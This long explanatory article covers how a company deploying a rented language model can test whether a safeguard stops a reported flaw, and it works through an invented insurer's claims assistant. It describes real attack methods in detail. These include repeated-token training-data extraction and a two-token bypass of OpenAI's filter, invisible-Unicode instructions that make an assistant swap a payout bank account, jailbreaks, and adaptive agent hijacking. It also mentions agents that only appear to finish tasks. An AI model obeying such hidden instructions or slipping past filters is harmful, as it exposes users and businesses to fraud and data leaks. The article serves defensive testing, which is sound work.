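# Testing whether a deployer's safeguard stops a reported AI model flaw

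## What a deployer has to show

Most companies that sell a product containing an AI language model did not train the model. The upstream developer trains it and is the only one that can change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The deployer pays for access to the model and builds a product or service around it. If someone reports a flaw that the upstream developer has not fixed, the deployer can still put a safeguard around the model, but it then has to find out whether the safeguard works. An early case of a deployer checking such a safeguard ran from the summer of 2023 to January 2024.

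### The repeated-word case

In July 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities noticed that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, did so for a while and then drifted into unrelated text. Some of that text came word for word from its training data, which *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of web text. The researchers counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads as single units. They recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200 in queries. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days and published in November.

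Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to refuse prompts that repeated a single token many times. Dropbox, the file-storage company, had a stake in this because it ran AI features for its customers on OpenAI's models. In April 2023, its security staff had found that repeated character sequences in the user-controlled part of a prompt could make the model disregard the surrounding instructions.

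*Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how Dropbox tested OpenAI's new filter. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI's service refused a prompt that repeated one token. On 8 January, Dropbox repeated a string that the model reads as two tokens, and GPT-3.5 replied with text from the public manual of a software tool, including 43 consecutive tokens that matched the manual. The next day, GPT-4 responded to a different repeated two-token phrase with a long passage from the Book of Genesis. The filter had checked only for single repeated tokens. Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI had widened the filter to cover repeated sequences.

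The original filter matched and stopped the attack in the published paper, which dealt with single tokens, so it would be unfair to call its design careless.

### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

The researchers who found the repeated-word attack warned about this outcome when they released their work. They distinguished a vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone could attack, from an exploit, which is a particular attack that uses the weakness to do harm. The repeated-word prompt was an exploit that used two vulnerabilities: the model had memorised part of its training data, and long repetition could make it stop behaving as the chat assistant it was trained to be. A filter on repeated words blocks this exploit but fixes neither vulnerability.

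Later research supports both parts of the warning. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the drift to a mechanism inside several open models. These models give the first token an unusually large share of their attention, which seems to help them write fluently. To do so, an early layer has to mark which token came first. In Meta's LLaMA-2, this layer cannot tell a long run of identical tokens from a single opening token, so it marks the repeats too, and the output drifts. The researchers could then build inputs from different tokens, with no exact repetition, that trigger the same internal response. A filter that counts repeats would let such inputs through. However, the researchers did not measure how often these inputs leak training data, and they worked on open models rather than on ChatGPT.

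The same team also developed a repair that holds one internal value at its normal level. It stopped the drift in their examples and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points, though they don't consider it a complete fix. A deployer that rents a model can't make this kind of repair because it requires access to the model's internals.

Memorisation has also outlasted the exploit, since models can reproduce memorised text without being asked to repeat a word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 in which four commercial models were given the opening of a book and asked to continue it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, producing about 77% and 70% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly verbatim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% of the book, but only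 after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. GPT-4.1 also needed a jailbreak, and refused to continue after the first chapter. The high percentages are not typical, as most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% of the text or less.

The distinction matters in practice because a deployer usually cannot fix a vulnerability in a model, whereas it often can fix one in ordinary software. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, makes the comparison with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from a single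 stream, where an instruction inside a document arrives in the same way as an instruction from the company that runs the product. David C concludes that this weakness, known as prompt injection, may never have a complete remedy, and advises builders to reduce how often it succeeds and how much damage it can do.

### Flaws, wrappers and wrapped systems

Flaws include more than security holes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting system, defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate a policy, written or understood, about the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist before anyone is harmed and without anyone intending harm. The definition suits deployers because the policy can be their own. For example, if a bank has a rule that only the account holder can change an address,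 a model that makes it possible to break this rule has a flaw in the bank's product, even if the upstream developer has no rule about addresses. Someone who finds a flaw describes it in a flaw report, which states which system has it, how to trigger it and what harm follows.

A wrapper is anything the deployer puts around the model to stop a flaw without changing the weights. Wrappers come in three kinds:

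- A filter inspects the text on its way into or out of the model, and blocks or alters some of it.
- An added instruction goes into the system prompt, the standing text that the deployer sends to the model with every request.
- A restriction limits what the product can do, whatever the model outputs. The deployer might remove a tool or require a person's approval for an action.

According to David C, marking outside material as data in the prompt can make an attack harder, but a filter that blocks known bad phrases deserves suspicion because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. David C gives the most weight to restrictions that ordinary software enforces, since these hold even after the model has followed the wrong instruction.

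These requirements apply to a product, but a flaw report often concerns a model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that one model reaches people through a website, through direct programming access and inside other companies' products, and that they need to know which of these a report refers to. The bare model is the model called directly, without anything the deployer has added. The wrapped system is the whole product as users reach it, consisting of the model, wrapper, retrieved documents, tools and memory. A test of the bare model establishes that the flaw exists, but not whether the product's users face it. The test can overstate their exposure, because the product might convert uploaded files in a way that happens to destroy the trigger before it reaches the model. It can also understate their exposure, because the product might store notes from earlier conversations and feed them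 back in later, which opens a route that no test of the bare model would cover.

### Three claims of rising strength

A deployer can make the modest claim that a wrapper stops the reported input from working. To support it, the tester runs the input on the product without the wrapper and sees the harm, then turns the wrapper on and runs the input again. Unless the harm appears without the wrapper, a clean result with it means little, because the input may never have worked in this product. Both tests need repeated runs, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Breitenbach and Wood could not always get the Genesis passage back, even with the same phrase. Their refused request of 4 January was evidence for this modest claim, and the claim was true. Companies do make this kind of claim. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks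 one specific reported technique in over 99% of cases.

A deployer makes a stronger claim when it says that variants no longer work either. A variant is an input that triggers the same flaw through a different wording, format, language or route. To support this claim, the deployer has to test a collection of variants, including a held-out set that the people tuning the wrapper never see. Otherwise the wrapper may work on little beyond the examples they used to tune it. OpenAI's first filter failed on variants four days after Dropbox saw it pass the simpler test.

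No one can list every variant. Some are easy to think of, since anyone who reads that repeating one token causes trouble might try repeating two, but Yona and colleagues had to study the model's internal workings to find the inputs they built. A claim based on even a large collection therefore covers only the kinds of variant in it, and the deployer should name those kinds when making the claim.

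The most demanding claim is that the harm does not occur even when an attacker adapts. Supporting it requires adaptive red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the wrapped system, watch how the wrapper responds and change their approach accordingly. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than a fixed set of tests. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, in a simulated workplace where some of the data contained malicious instructions. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop attacks for this model and tried them on other tasks they had set aside.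 The success rate rose to 81%. Since the model was the same in both measurements, the first figure mostly reflected how old the attacks were.

That was a single model, and it is now old. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers 13 leading models, which more than 400 participants attacked over 250,000 times. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so defences still matter, but a deployer that says no attacker could ever succeed is claiming more than any of these models achieved.

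A deployer who claims that a safeguard stops adaptive attackers has to state who attacked the system, for how long, and how much they knew about the wrapper. Failed attacks can make the claim more credible but cannot prove it, because the next attacker may try something else. A restriction on what the product can do can provide stronger evidence for the harm it covers. If the product has no function that performs a certain action, no prompt can make the model perform it, and the deployer can show this from the program's code and permissions instead of a sample of prompts. The deployer still has to check whether the same harm can happen another way, for instance if a staff member acts on what the model wrote.

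### Flaws with and without an attacker

How far up this scale a deployer has to go depends largely on whether anyone would want to cause the harm. The reporting form by Longpre and colleagues includes a yes-or-no question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

When nobody has a reason to trigger a flaw deliberately, the deployer should show how often it still occurs in real traffic, using test inputs that resemble that traffic in kind and proportion. Suppose a model swaps the day and the month when it reads a date in one document out of 500. A company that handles 20,000 documents a month can expect about 40 wrong dates, and a safeguard that cuts the rate to one in 5,000 leaves about four. Whether four a month is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong date does.

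The same tenfold improvement can provide almost no protection against an attacker, because someone who finds the one variant in a thousand that gets through will send that variant every time. Attackers can also retry. When CAISI ran five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. That average doesn't reflect how widely the tasks differed in severity, from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program. When attackers are involved, the relevant measure is the most harmful outcome that the best available attack can reach.

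The two measures can differ widely, as they did for ChatGPT in 2023. Nasr and colleagues found that its model appeared about 50 times more private than any earlier model when tested with the extraction methods known at the time. Their new prompt made it emit training data 150 times more often. A deployer that had sampled only its ordinary traffic would probably have seen no problem.

Some flaws require both measures. In the book experiments, two models continued the text on a plain request, which a user might make innocently, and two did so only after a jailbreak. Ahmed and colleagues point out that courts weighing copyright claims may care how easily the text can be extracted. A publisher whose chatbot has this flaw would need to know how often readers receive copied pages by accident and how much a determined person could extract.

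### The running example: an insurer's claims assistant

The example used from here on is invented, but its flaw is of a real kind. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can display, includes a disused block of characters that mirrors ordinary English letters and punctuation. Almost no font displays these characters, so a person reading the text doesn't see them. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read the invisible characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them.

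Upstream developers do not always agree that a reported flaw is theirs to fix. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, demonstrated ASCII smuggling in Google's Gemini. Google classed it as social engineering, which means tricking people rather than systems, and left the responsibility with users. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records the same refusal. A company that had built on Gemini would therefore have had to deal with the flaw itself.

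The invented insurer is in that position. Its customers upload invoices, letters and forms, and software extracts the text and passes it to a claims assistant built on another company's model. The assistant summarises each claim for a human claims handler and can update the claim record, including the bank account that receives the payout. The insurer receives a report that the model obeys instructions written in invisible characters, and that a document containing such an instruction can make the assistant replace the payout account. The upstream developer has confirmed the behaviour but not fixed it. An attacker has to write the instruction deliberately, but the attacker need not be the customer. A dishonest repair shop could place the text in an invoice that the customer then uploads in good faith.

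The insurer considers three wrappers. The easiest to add is a line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore hidden text, which takes minutes. It relies on the model giving that line priority over the attacker's, even though both reach the model as tokens in the same stream. The line might even make the model more likely to obey the hidden text, because it is a weak hint that such text exists. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of whether models obey invisible instructions, varies how much information models get about the hidden characters, from none to full rules for decoding them. The insurer would have to test whether the warning makes the flaw worse.

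The second candidate is a filter that strips the invisible characters from every document before the model sees it. The filter should work every time for the characters on its list, but it will miss any others. *Reverse CAPTCHA* tests the disused block and also a second method, which encodes letters in zero-width characters from elsewhere in Unicode. A filter written from the flaw report alone might cover only the block. The filter would also miss an instruction in ordinary letters, printed in white on a white page. David C gives a similar example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The insurer has to decide before it tests whether white text counts as a variant of the reported flaw or as a separate one, because this determines what goes into the collection of variants.

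The third candidate is a rule, enforced by the insurer's own software, that lets only a handler, not the assistant, change payout details. The rule does not depend on recognising hidden text, so it would also work against encodings that nobody has thought of yet. But the model still reads the hidden instruction and may follow it in other ways. It could write in its summary that the customer has asked for payment to a new account, and a handler who trusts the summary might make the change.

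## Reproducing the reported flaw

The insurer has to make the assistant fail without a wrapper before trying any of its three wrappers. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether a wrapper was responsible for a clean result. The insurer can also keep the successful reproduction as a test that fails today and should pass once the wrapper works.

Many published reports lack the detail needed to reproduce the flaw they describe. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) identified 205 vulnerabilities in open-source software in which a language model plays some part in the attack. To test whether AI agents could repair them, they needed a script for each one that triggered the vulnerability before the repair and could show afterwards whether it was gone. They had to drop 104 because the reports didn't identify the affected version, described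 the problem too vaguely, or left out steps and details of the environment. Those flaws were in ordinary code, where old versions are often still available to download. Reproducing a flaw is harder for a deployer that rents a model, because the old version may be gone and the same input can produce different outputs.

### What a flaw report should contain

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that a report name the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and state which policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend stating how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. A deployer needs that figure because a reporter who writes that an attack worked may have seen it work every time or once in 200 tries.

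Few reporting forms collect all the information developers need to fix a flaw. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems designed by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms range from seven fields, in the one OpenAI runs through the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, to 53, in the one from the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need the model's version, the access channel and the user's location, which determines the local law. Most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box, although a name like Claude covers several model families and versions. Only two of the forms include a question about whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, which affects how soon attackers might try it.

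The reporting form presented in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) has up to 30 fields but requires only six, because security researchers warned that long forms put people off. Reproduction steps and frequency are both optional. Even the paper's sample report gives the model version only as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", with no date, and the flaw's prevalence only as "uncommon", with no count. Few deployers will receive such reports soon, because the system was released as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

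For now a deployer is more likely to get something like CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities. Its note describes a jailbreak in which ChatGPT's safeguards failed to recognise forbidden requests once the conversation had moved to a historical period. The note names the product and two routes: direct prompting, which worked without logging in, and the search function, which required an account. CERT/CC's staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row, and the note says that OpenAI has mitigated it. A company with a product built on GPT-4o would still have to ask:

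- Which dated version of GPT-4o did the testers use, and on what day? The note gives the date on which OpenAI received the report and the date of publication, six weeks apart, but not the date of the tests.
- Does the jailbreak work through the API (the interface that lets other software call the model), under a deployer's own system prompt, or only in ChatGPT?
- How many attempts did the testers make in total, and how many succeeded?
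- What did OpenAI change? A change to the model might reach the deployer's product, whereas a new filter on the ChatGPT website would not.

### The three-arm test

Once the reporter has filled in what they can, the deployer keeps constant everything that could change between runs. It calls the model by a pinned version, an identifier that the provider promises to keep pointing at the same model, because an alias can switch to a newer model during the test. It also keeps the same system prompt, tools and sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. These should match the live product. Setting the randomness to zero makes runs easier to repeat, but the test then no longer measures the product customers use.

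Whether a flaw appears can depend on a setting that looks unrelated to it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* tested whether five models would obey invisible instructions, with and without a tool for running Python code. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in 0.8% of runs without the tool and 49.2% with it, because a model that can run code can write a short program to decode the invisible characters. Those averages include runs in which the prompt gave hints about the hidden text. When the prompt gave no hints, each model obeyed in at most 1.1% of runs without the tool and at most 11% with it.

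The deployer then sends the reported input through three arms (the medical-trial term for groups that differ only in their treatment): the bare model, the application with the wrapper off, and the application with the wrapper on. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI tests, isolates the effect of disguising an attack in the same way, by sending a model each harmful request once plainly and once in disguise, under the same settings.

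In the running example, the insurer hides an instruction in a repair invoice. The instruction tells the assistant to replace the payout account with an account that the insurer has opened for testing. The application runs on a copy of the claims database, so no real customer's record can change. The bare model has no database to change, so the tester gives it a dummy function with the same name and description as the assistant's real one, which only records that the model called it. The insurer tests the filter that strips invisible characters first, and gets these invented results:

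| Arm | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The model calls the dummy function with the test account | 41 of 50 |
| Application, wrapper off | The claim record holds the test account after the run | 33 of 50 |
| Application, wrapper on | The claim record holds the test account after the run | 0 of 50 |

The zero failures with the filter on are evidence that it works, because the same invoice changed the account in two-thirds of runs with the filter off. The 41 failures show that the upstream developer's model still has the flaw, which helps the insurer press for a fix. The difference between 41 and 33 could be chance, or something in the application might slightly hinder the attack. Zero failures in 50 runs means that the true failure rate is probably low, but doesn't prove that it is zero. Confidence limits show how low it is likely to be.

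The insurer should alternate between the arms instead of finishing one before starting the next, because a provider can change its service during a test. MLCommons planned to test ten models but ended up with eight after the company that hosted them changed its offering.

Each run also needs a full trace. For the insurer, the trace includes the document's text before and after conversion, what the filter removed, every call to the model with the model's version identifier, every tool call with its details, the final summary, and the claim record before and after the run. In the third arm, the traces should show that the filter removed hidden characters in all 50 runs and that the assistant then summarised the invoice as usual, because the account would also have stayed the same if the filter had crashed the upload.

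### Defining a failure by its outcome

The MLCommons team could not always reproduce the attack success rates that other researchers had published. Some of the attacks were years old, and newer models may resist them better. The researchers had also defined success differently. Some counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse, others if it made a real attempt to respond, and others only if the response achieved the harmful aim. A deployer who uses a different definition from the reporter's can therefore miss a real flaw or find one that doesn't exist.

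The safest definition of a failure is the harm itself. In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt, displayed a notice that it violated the usage policy, and then answered it anyway. A tester who counted notices would have recorded that the safeguard worked. For the insurer, a failure is a changed account in the claim record, whatever the filter logged and however suspicious the assistant sounded.

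Recording near misses separately is useful. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks on AI agents, records both whether the agent began to follow the attacker and whether the attack succeeded. If the assistant asks to change the account and the insurer's software rejects the request, the attack has failed, but the insurer has learned that only the software stopped it.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) shows how to automate such a definition. Each of its test cases contains yes-or-no checks on which tools the agent called, with what details, and which emails it sent. It scores the attack separately from the user's task because an agent can do both. It also counts a check that crashes as a no, which would be risky for a deployer to copy because a bug in the test could make a successful attack look blocked. The insurer should discard such runs and repeat them.

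Some harms, such as a summary that persuades a handler to change the account, leave no record in a database. A person or a model has to read the summary to detect them, because a search for the test account number would also flag a summary that warns the handler about a suspicious instruction in the invoice. *LivePI* tells its judge not to count an attack as successful merely because the planted instruction appears in the text.

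### How far to trust a judge

A judge can be an exact software check, a person, or another language model. Exact checks take little compute and are consistent, but they can only look for something definite. People understand what they read, but they are slow and do not always agree. Model judges can read thousands of outputs quickly, but recent studies have found that they can greatly overcount or undercount flaws.

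In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judge models the same 900 responses to jailbreak attempts to sort into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, labelled none of the responses from Google's Gemma 3 12B as compliant. The study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 of them as compliant. The two judges still agreed on 78% of the responses, because most were clear refusals. Llama labelled 96 of the 128 as evasions, apparently because many presented the harmful content within a story or a historical account. If a deployer had used Llama to test a wrapper, the test would have shown complete success even with no wrapper in place.

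Larger judges agreed more closely, but even without the three small models, the highest compliance rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of responses. The study has no agreed correct answers, so it can't show which judge was right. However, people who read samples of the responses found compliance more often than the reference judge did, at 27.1% against 16.5% for one model and 28.2% against 14.9% for the other. The human readers also disagreed at times, with two readers of the same response choosing the same label 85% of the time for one model and 79% for the other.

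*Other judges flag too many harmless responses.* In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance, and averaging their scores did not help. These were hard cases because one judge had already flagged every response, so the judges would probably do better on a normal mix that includes plain refusals. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge did this much less often but agreed less with human readers overall.

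Missed failures make a wrapper look better than it is. False alarms in the wrapper-off arm can make a deployer think it has reproduced the flaw when it hasn't.

Model judges can do well when the question is narrow. In *PISmith* (2026), another study of planted instructions, human readers agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 196 of 200 responses. The judge only had to decide whether the response carried out the planted task, which was usually obvious, as when an assistant announced an invented service outage instead of answering the user. *Beyond Instruction Override* narrows the question further. Its software extracts one piece of text, such as the body of an email, asks the judge the same yes-or-no question about it three times, and takes the majority answer. The insurer could extract the claim summary and ask whether it advises paying into a new account.

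Judges are less reliable at telling whether an agent did what it claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five models could tell runs in which an agent had completed its task from runs in which it had only appeared to. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on the main benchmark, even with a full description of the correct result. The judges tended to take a long series of actions as a sign that the work was done. So if the assistant writes that it has not changed the payout account, the insurer should check the account itself.

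Before relying on a model judge, the deployer should have a person label some runs from every arm, including runs the judge passed, and compare each label with the judge's verdict. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a judge can match human readers' overall rate and still be wrong about individual responses. It also recommends recording the judge's version and prompt, because a judge that passed its checks may behave differently after its underlying model is replaced. Measuring the judge's errors also lets the deployer correct the failure rate for them. MLCommons found that its evaluator made more errors than it had aimed for, and partly for that reason did not publish each model's results by type of harm.

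### Using a harmless marker

Some flaws make a model produce material that nobody should generate for a test, such as instructions for building a weapon. A tester can often substitute a marker, a harmless output that appears only if the flaw has worked. *Reverse CAPTCHA* uses trivia questions with invisible instructions to give a specific wrong answer, so a reply with that answer shows that the model followed them. The insurer's test account serves the same purpose. Markers make exact checks possible and can also prevent trouble with the provider. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending harmful text to them for judging often got accounts suspended.

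Exact checks for a marker still need human review. On ordinary trivia questions with no hidden text, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 82% to 62% when it had the Python tool. *Reverse CAPTCHA* attributes the drop to longer answers that the matching rule failed to recognise, rather than to a loss of knowledge.

The marker also has to resemble the attack it replaces. Claude Opus 4 followed harmless hidden instructions in 32.0% of runs. When the hidden text told it to ignore its previous instructions, the rate fell to 23.9%, even though those runs always included the full rules for decoding the text. The insurer can avoid most of this problem by using the wording of the reported attack and changing only the account number. A jailbreak is harder to imitate, because the test is of the model's refusal to produce dangerous content, and the model may not refuse a harmless request. A deployer could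 use a mild request that the model normally refuses, but success with that would not prove that the jailbreak works for weapons.

### When the flaw does not appear

If neither the bare model nor the unprotected application shows the flaw, the reporter may still be right, because the tester might have used a different version or route. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, GPT-5.2 followed one kind of invisible text in 20.6% of runs and another kind in 0.1%, while Claude Opus 4 was more susceptible to the second kind. An invoice that triggers the flaw in one company's model may therefore not trigger it in another's. The insurer should ask the reporter for the exact model identifier and repeat the test along the reporter's route.

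The upstream developer might also have fixed the flaw without announcing it. Longpre and colleagues note that users of an online service often can't see which version they have, and that a flaw may stop reproducing after a fix. If an older pinned version is still available, the deployer can test it. If only the older version shows the flaw, that suggests the newer model has changed. If neither does, the provider may have put a filter in front of all its models. Such a filter can be narrow, as OpenAI's first one against repeated words was, so it is worth trying a few variants of the reported prompt before closing the report.

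Sometimes the report leaves out context that the flaw depends on, such as an earlier message, a stored note, a tool or a line in the system prompt. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, adding rules for decoding the hidden text raised the rate at which the same model obeyed the same kind of text by up to 95 percentage points. The deployer should ask for the whole conversation, not just the last prompt. The application can also supply the missing context, in which case the application fails but the bare model does not.

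A rare flaw can also fail to appear by chance. One that appears in 2% of runs has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 50. The reporter may have tried hundreds of times and sent in the one success, so it helps to ask how many attempts they made. Reading some of the transcripts also helps, because the flaw may have appeared and the judge missed it.

If the bare model fails but the application with its wrapper off does not, the insurer's text-extraction software may be dropping the invisible characters. That would protect customers only until an update changes the software's behaviour, or until someone pastes the text into a message instead of uploading a file. The insurer can find the step that removes the characters by comparing the document's text before and after conversion, then make that step a deliberate part of the defence, with its own test. To test the filter, however, the insurer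 has to insert the hidden characters after conversion. Otherwise the filter would receive clean text in all 50 runs, and the zero in the third arm would be due to the extraction software.

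## How many test runs a pass requires

After 50 runs with its filter and no failures, the insurer has to work out how low a failure rate these tests can establish and how low a rate it needs.

### Why the same input can pass once and fail the next time

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. So the assistant can ignore a hidden instruction in one run and obey it in the next, even if the insurer has changed nothing. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 coding prompts three to five times each on Anthropic's models, and some passed every check in one run but failed in another.

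Commercial services usually don't give repeatable output even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the likeliest token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many customers in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. That size depends on how busy the service is, which a customer can't control. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting tiny differences can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

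Other causes include the reuse of stored calculations and small routing changes in models that send each token through only some of their parts, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also lists the number and version of the graphics chips. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, because an early difference can carry through the rest of the working.

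Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often such variation changes a safety verdict. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model, got different labels across the five runs. At the highest temperature, 13% to 24% did. The judge's own inconsistency caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model at temperature zero. Larsen recommends one run per request at temperature zero and three at low temperatures. That is enough to find a model's usual response to a request, but not to rule out a rare harmful one.

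*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results. A hidden instruction that works in 30% of live runs could fail in every run at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. The insurer should repeat the test at the temperature used in live operation and spread the runs over busy and quiet hours.

### What a clean result rules out

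If a wrapper's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen runs, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After the insurer's 50 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. After 300 clean runs, it could be as high as 1.0%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 2,995 clean runs. After five clean runs of a prompt, the most that Chishti and colleagues could have seen, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

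The insurer also tests its simplest wrapper, a line in the system prompt that tells the model to ignore hidden text. It writes ten variants of the hidden instruction and runs each one 30 times. The payout account changes in 6 of the 300 runs, or 2%. If the runs were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, would be 0.7% to 4.3%. The one-sided method used for the clean results gives an upper limit of 3.9%. The filter never failed, but its upper limit of 5.8% is higher than both of these upper limits. The insurer therefore has no statistical grounds yet for calling the filter better and needs to test it with more runs.

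### What retries do to a small failure rate

An attacker whose first document fails can send another. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the system-prompt wrapper, with p at 2%, an attacker with 50 tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance ranges from about 30% to about 89% across the confidence interval for p.

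The same formula shows how much protection a clean test result guarantees:

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible | Chance that one of 50 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

Tries are often not independent. If a filter treats a file the same way every time, an attacker who uploads that file 50 times has in effect made only one try. If the insurer suspends a customer after two suspicious documents, the attacker never gets 50 tries. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts.

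The formula is also inaccurate when some inputs work much more often than others. Suppose the average is 2% because one invoice in 50 works every time and the rest never do. An attacker who picks an invoice at random and keeps resending it has a 2% chance of success, however many times they try. One who sends 50 different invoices has a 64% chance, and one who knows which invoice works needs only one try. Differences like these between tasks probably explain why the average success rate in CAISI's hijacking tests rose only from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts. If every task had the same 57% rate, 25 independent attempts would almost always include at least one success.

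Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for these differences in a forecast by assuming that each harmful request has its own success rate and estimating how those rates are spread. They derive that the share of requests that have failed on every attempt shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where N is the number of attempts and a small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero. For example, if half the requests fail on all 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 20% will still have failed after 1,000. If all the requests had the same success rate, only about 0.1% would. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. *How Do Large Language Monkeys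 Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes similar curves in earlier experiments, both for jailbreaks and for models that repeatedly attempted mathematical problems.

Feng and colleagues also found that success on the first attempt can be a poor guide to success after many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the 15th. An insurer should therefore compare two wrappers at the number of attempts an attacker will get.

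The same arithmetic applies when thousands of people each send one request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each request its own probability of producing the bad output, p1, p2 and so on. The chance of at least one bad output is then 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn), and a few requests with high probabilities can account for most of it. The researchers estimated the probability for every test request and extrapolated from the ten highest. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but too loose for a pass mark, since a forecast of 0.1% could mean a true risk of 1%. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. A deployer can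 still adopt the practice of recording a failure rate for each variant and looking at the worst.

### Why repeats of one variant are not independent evidence

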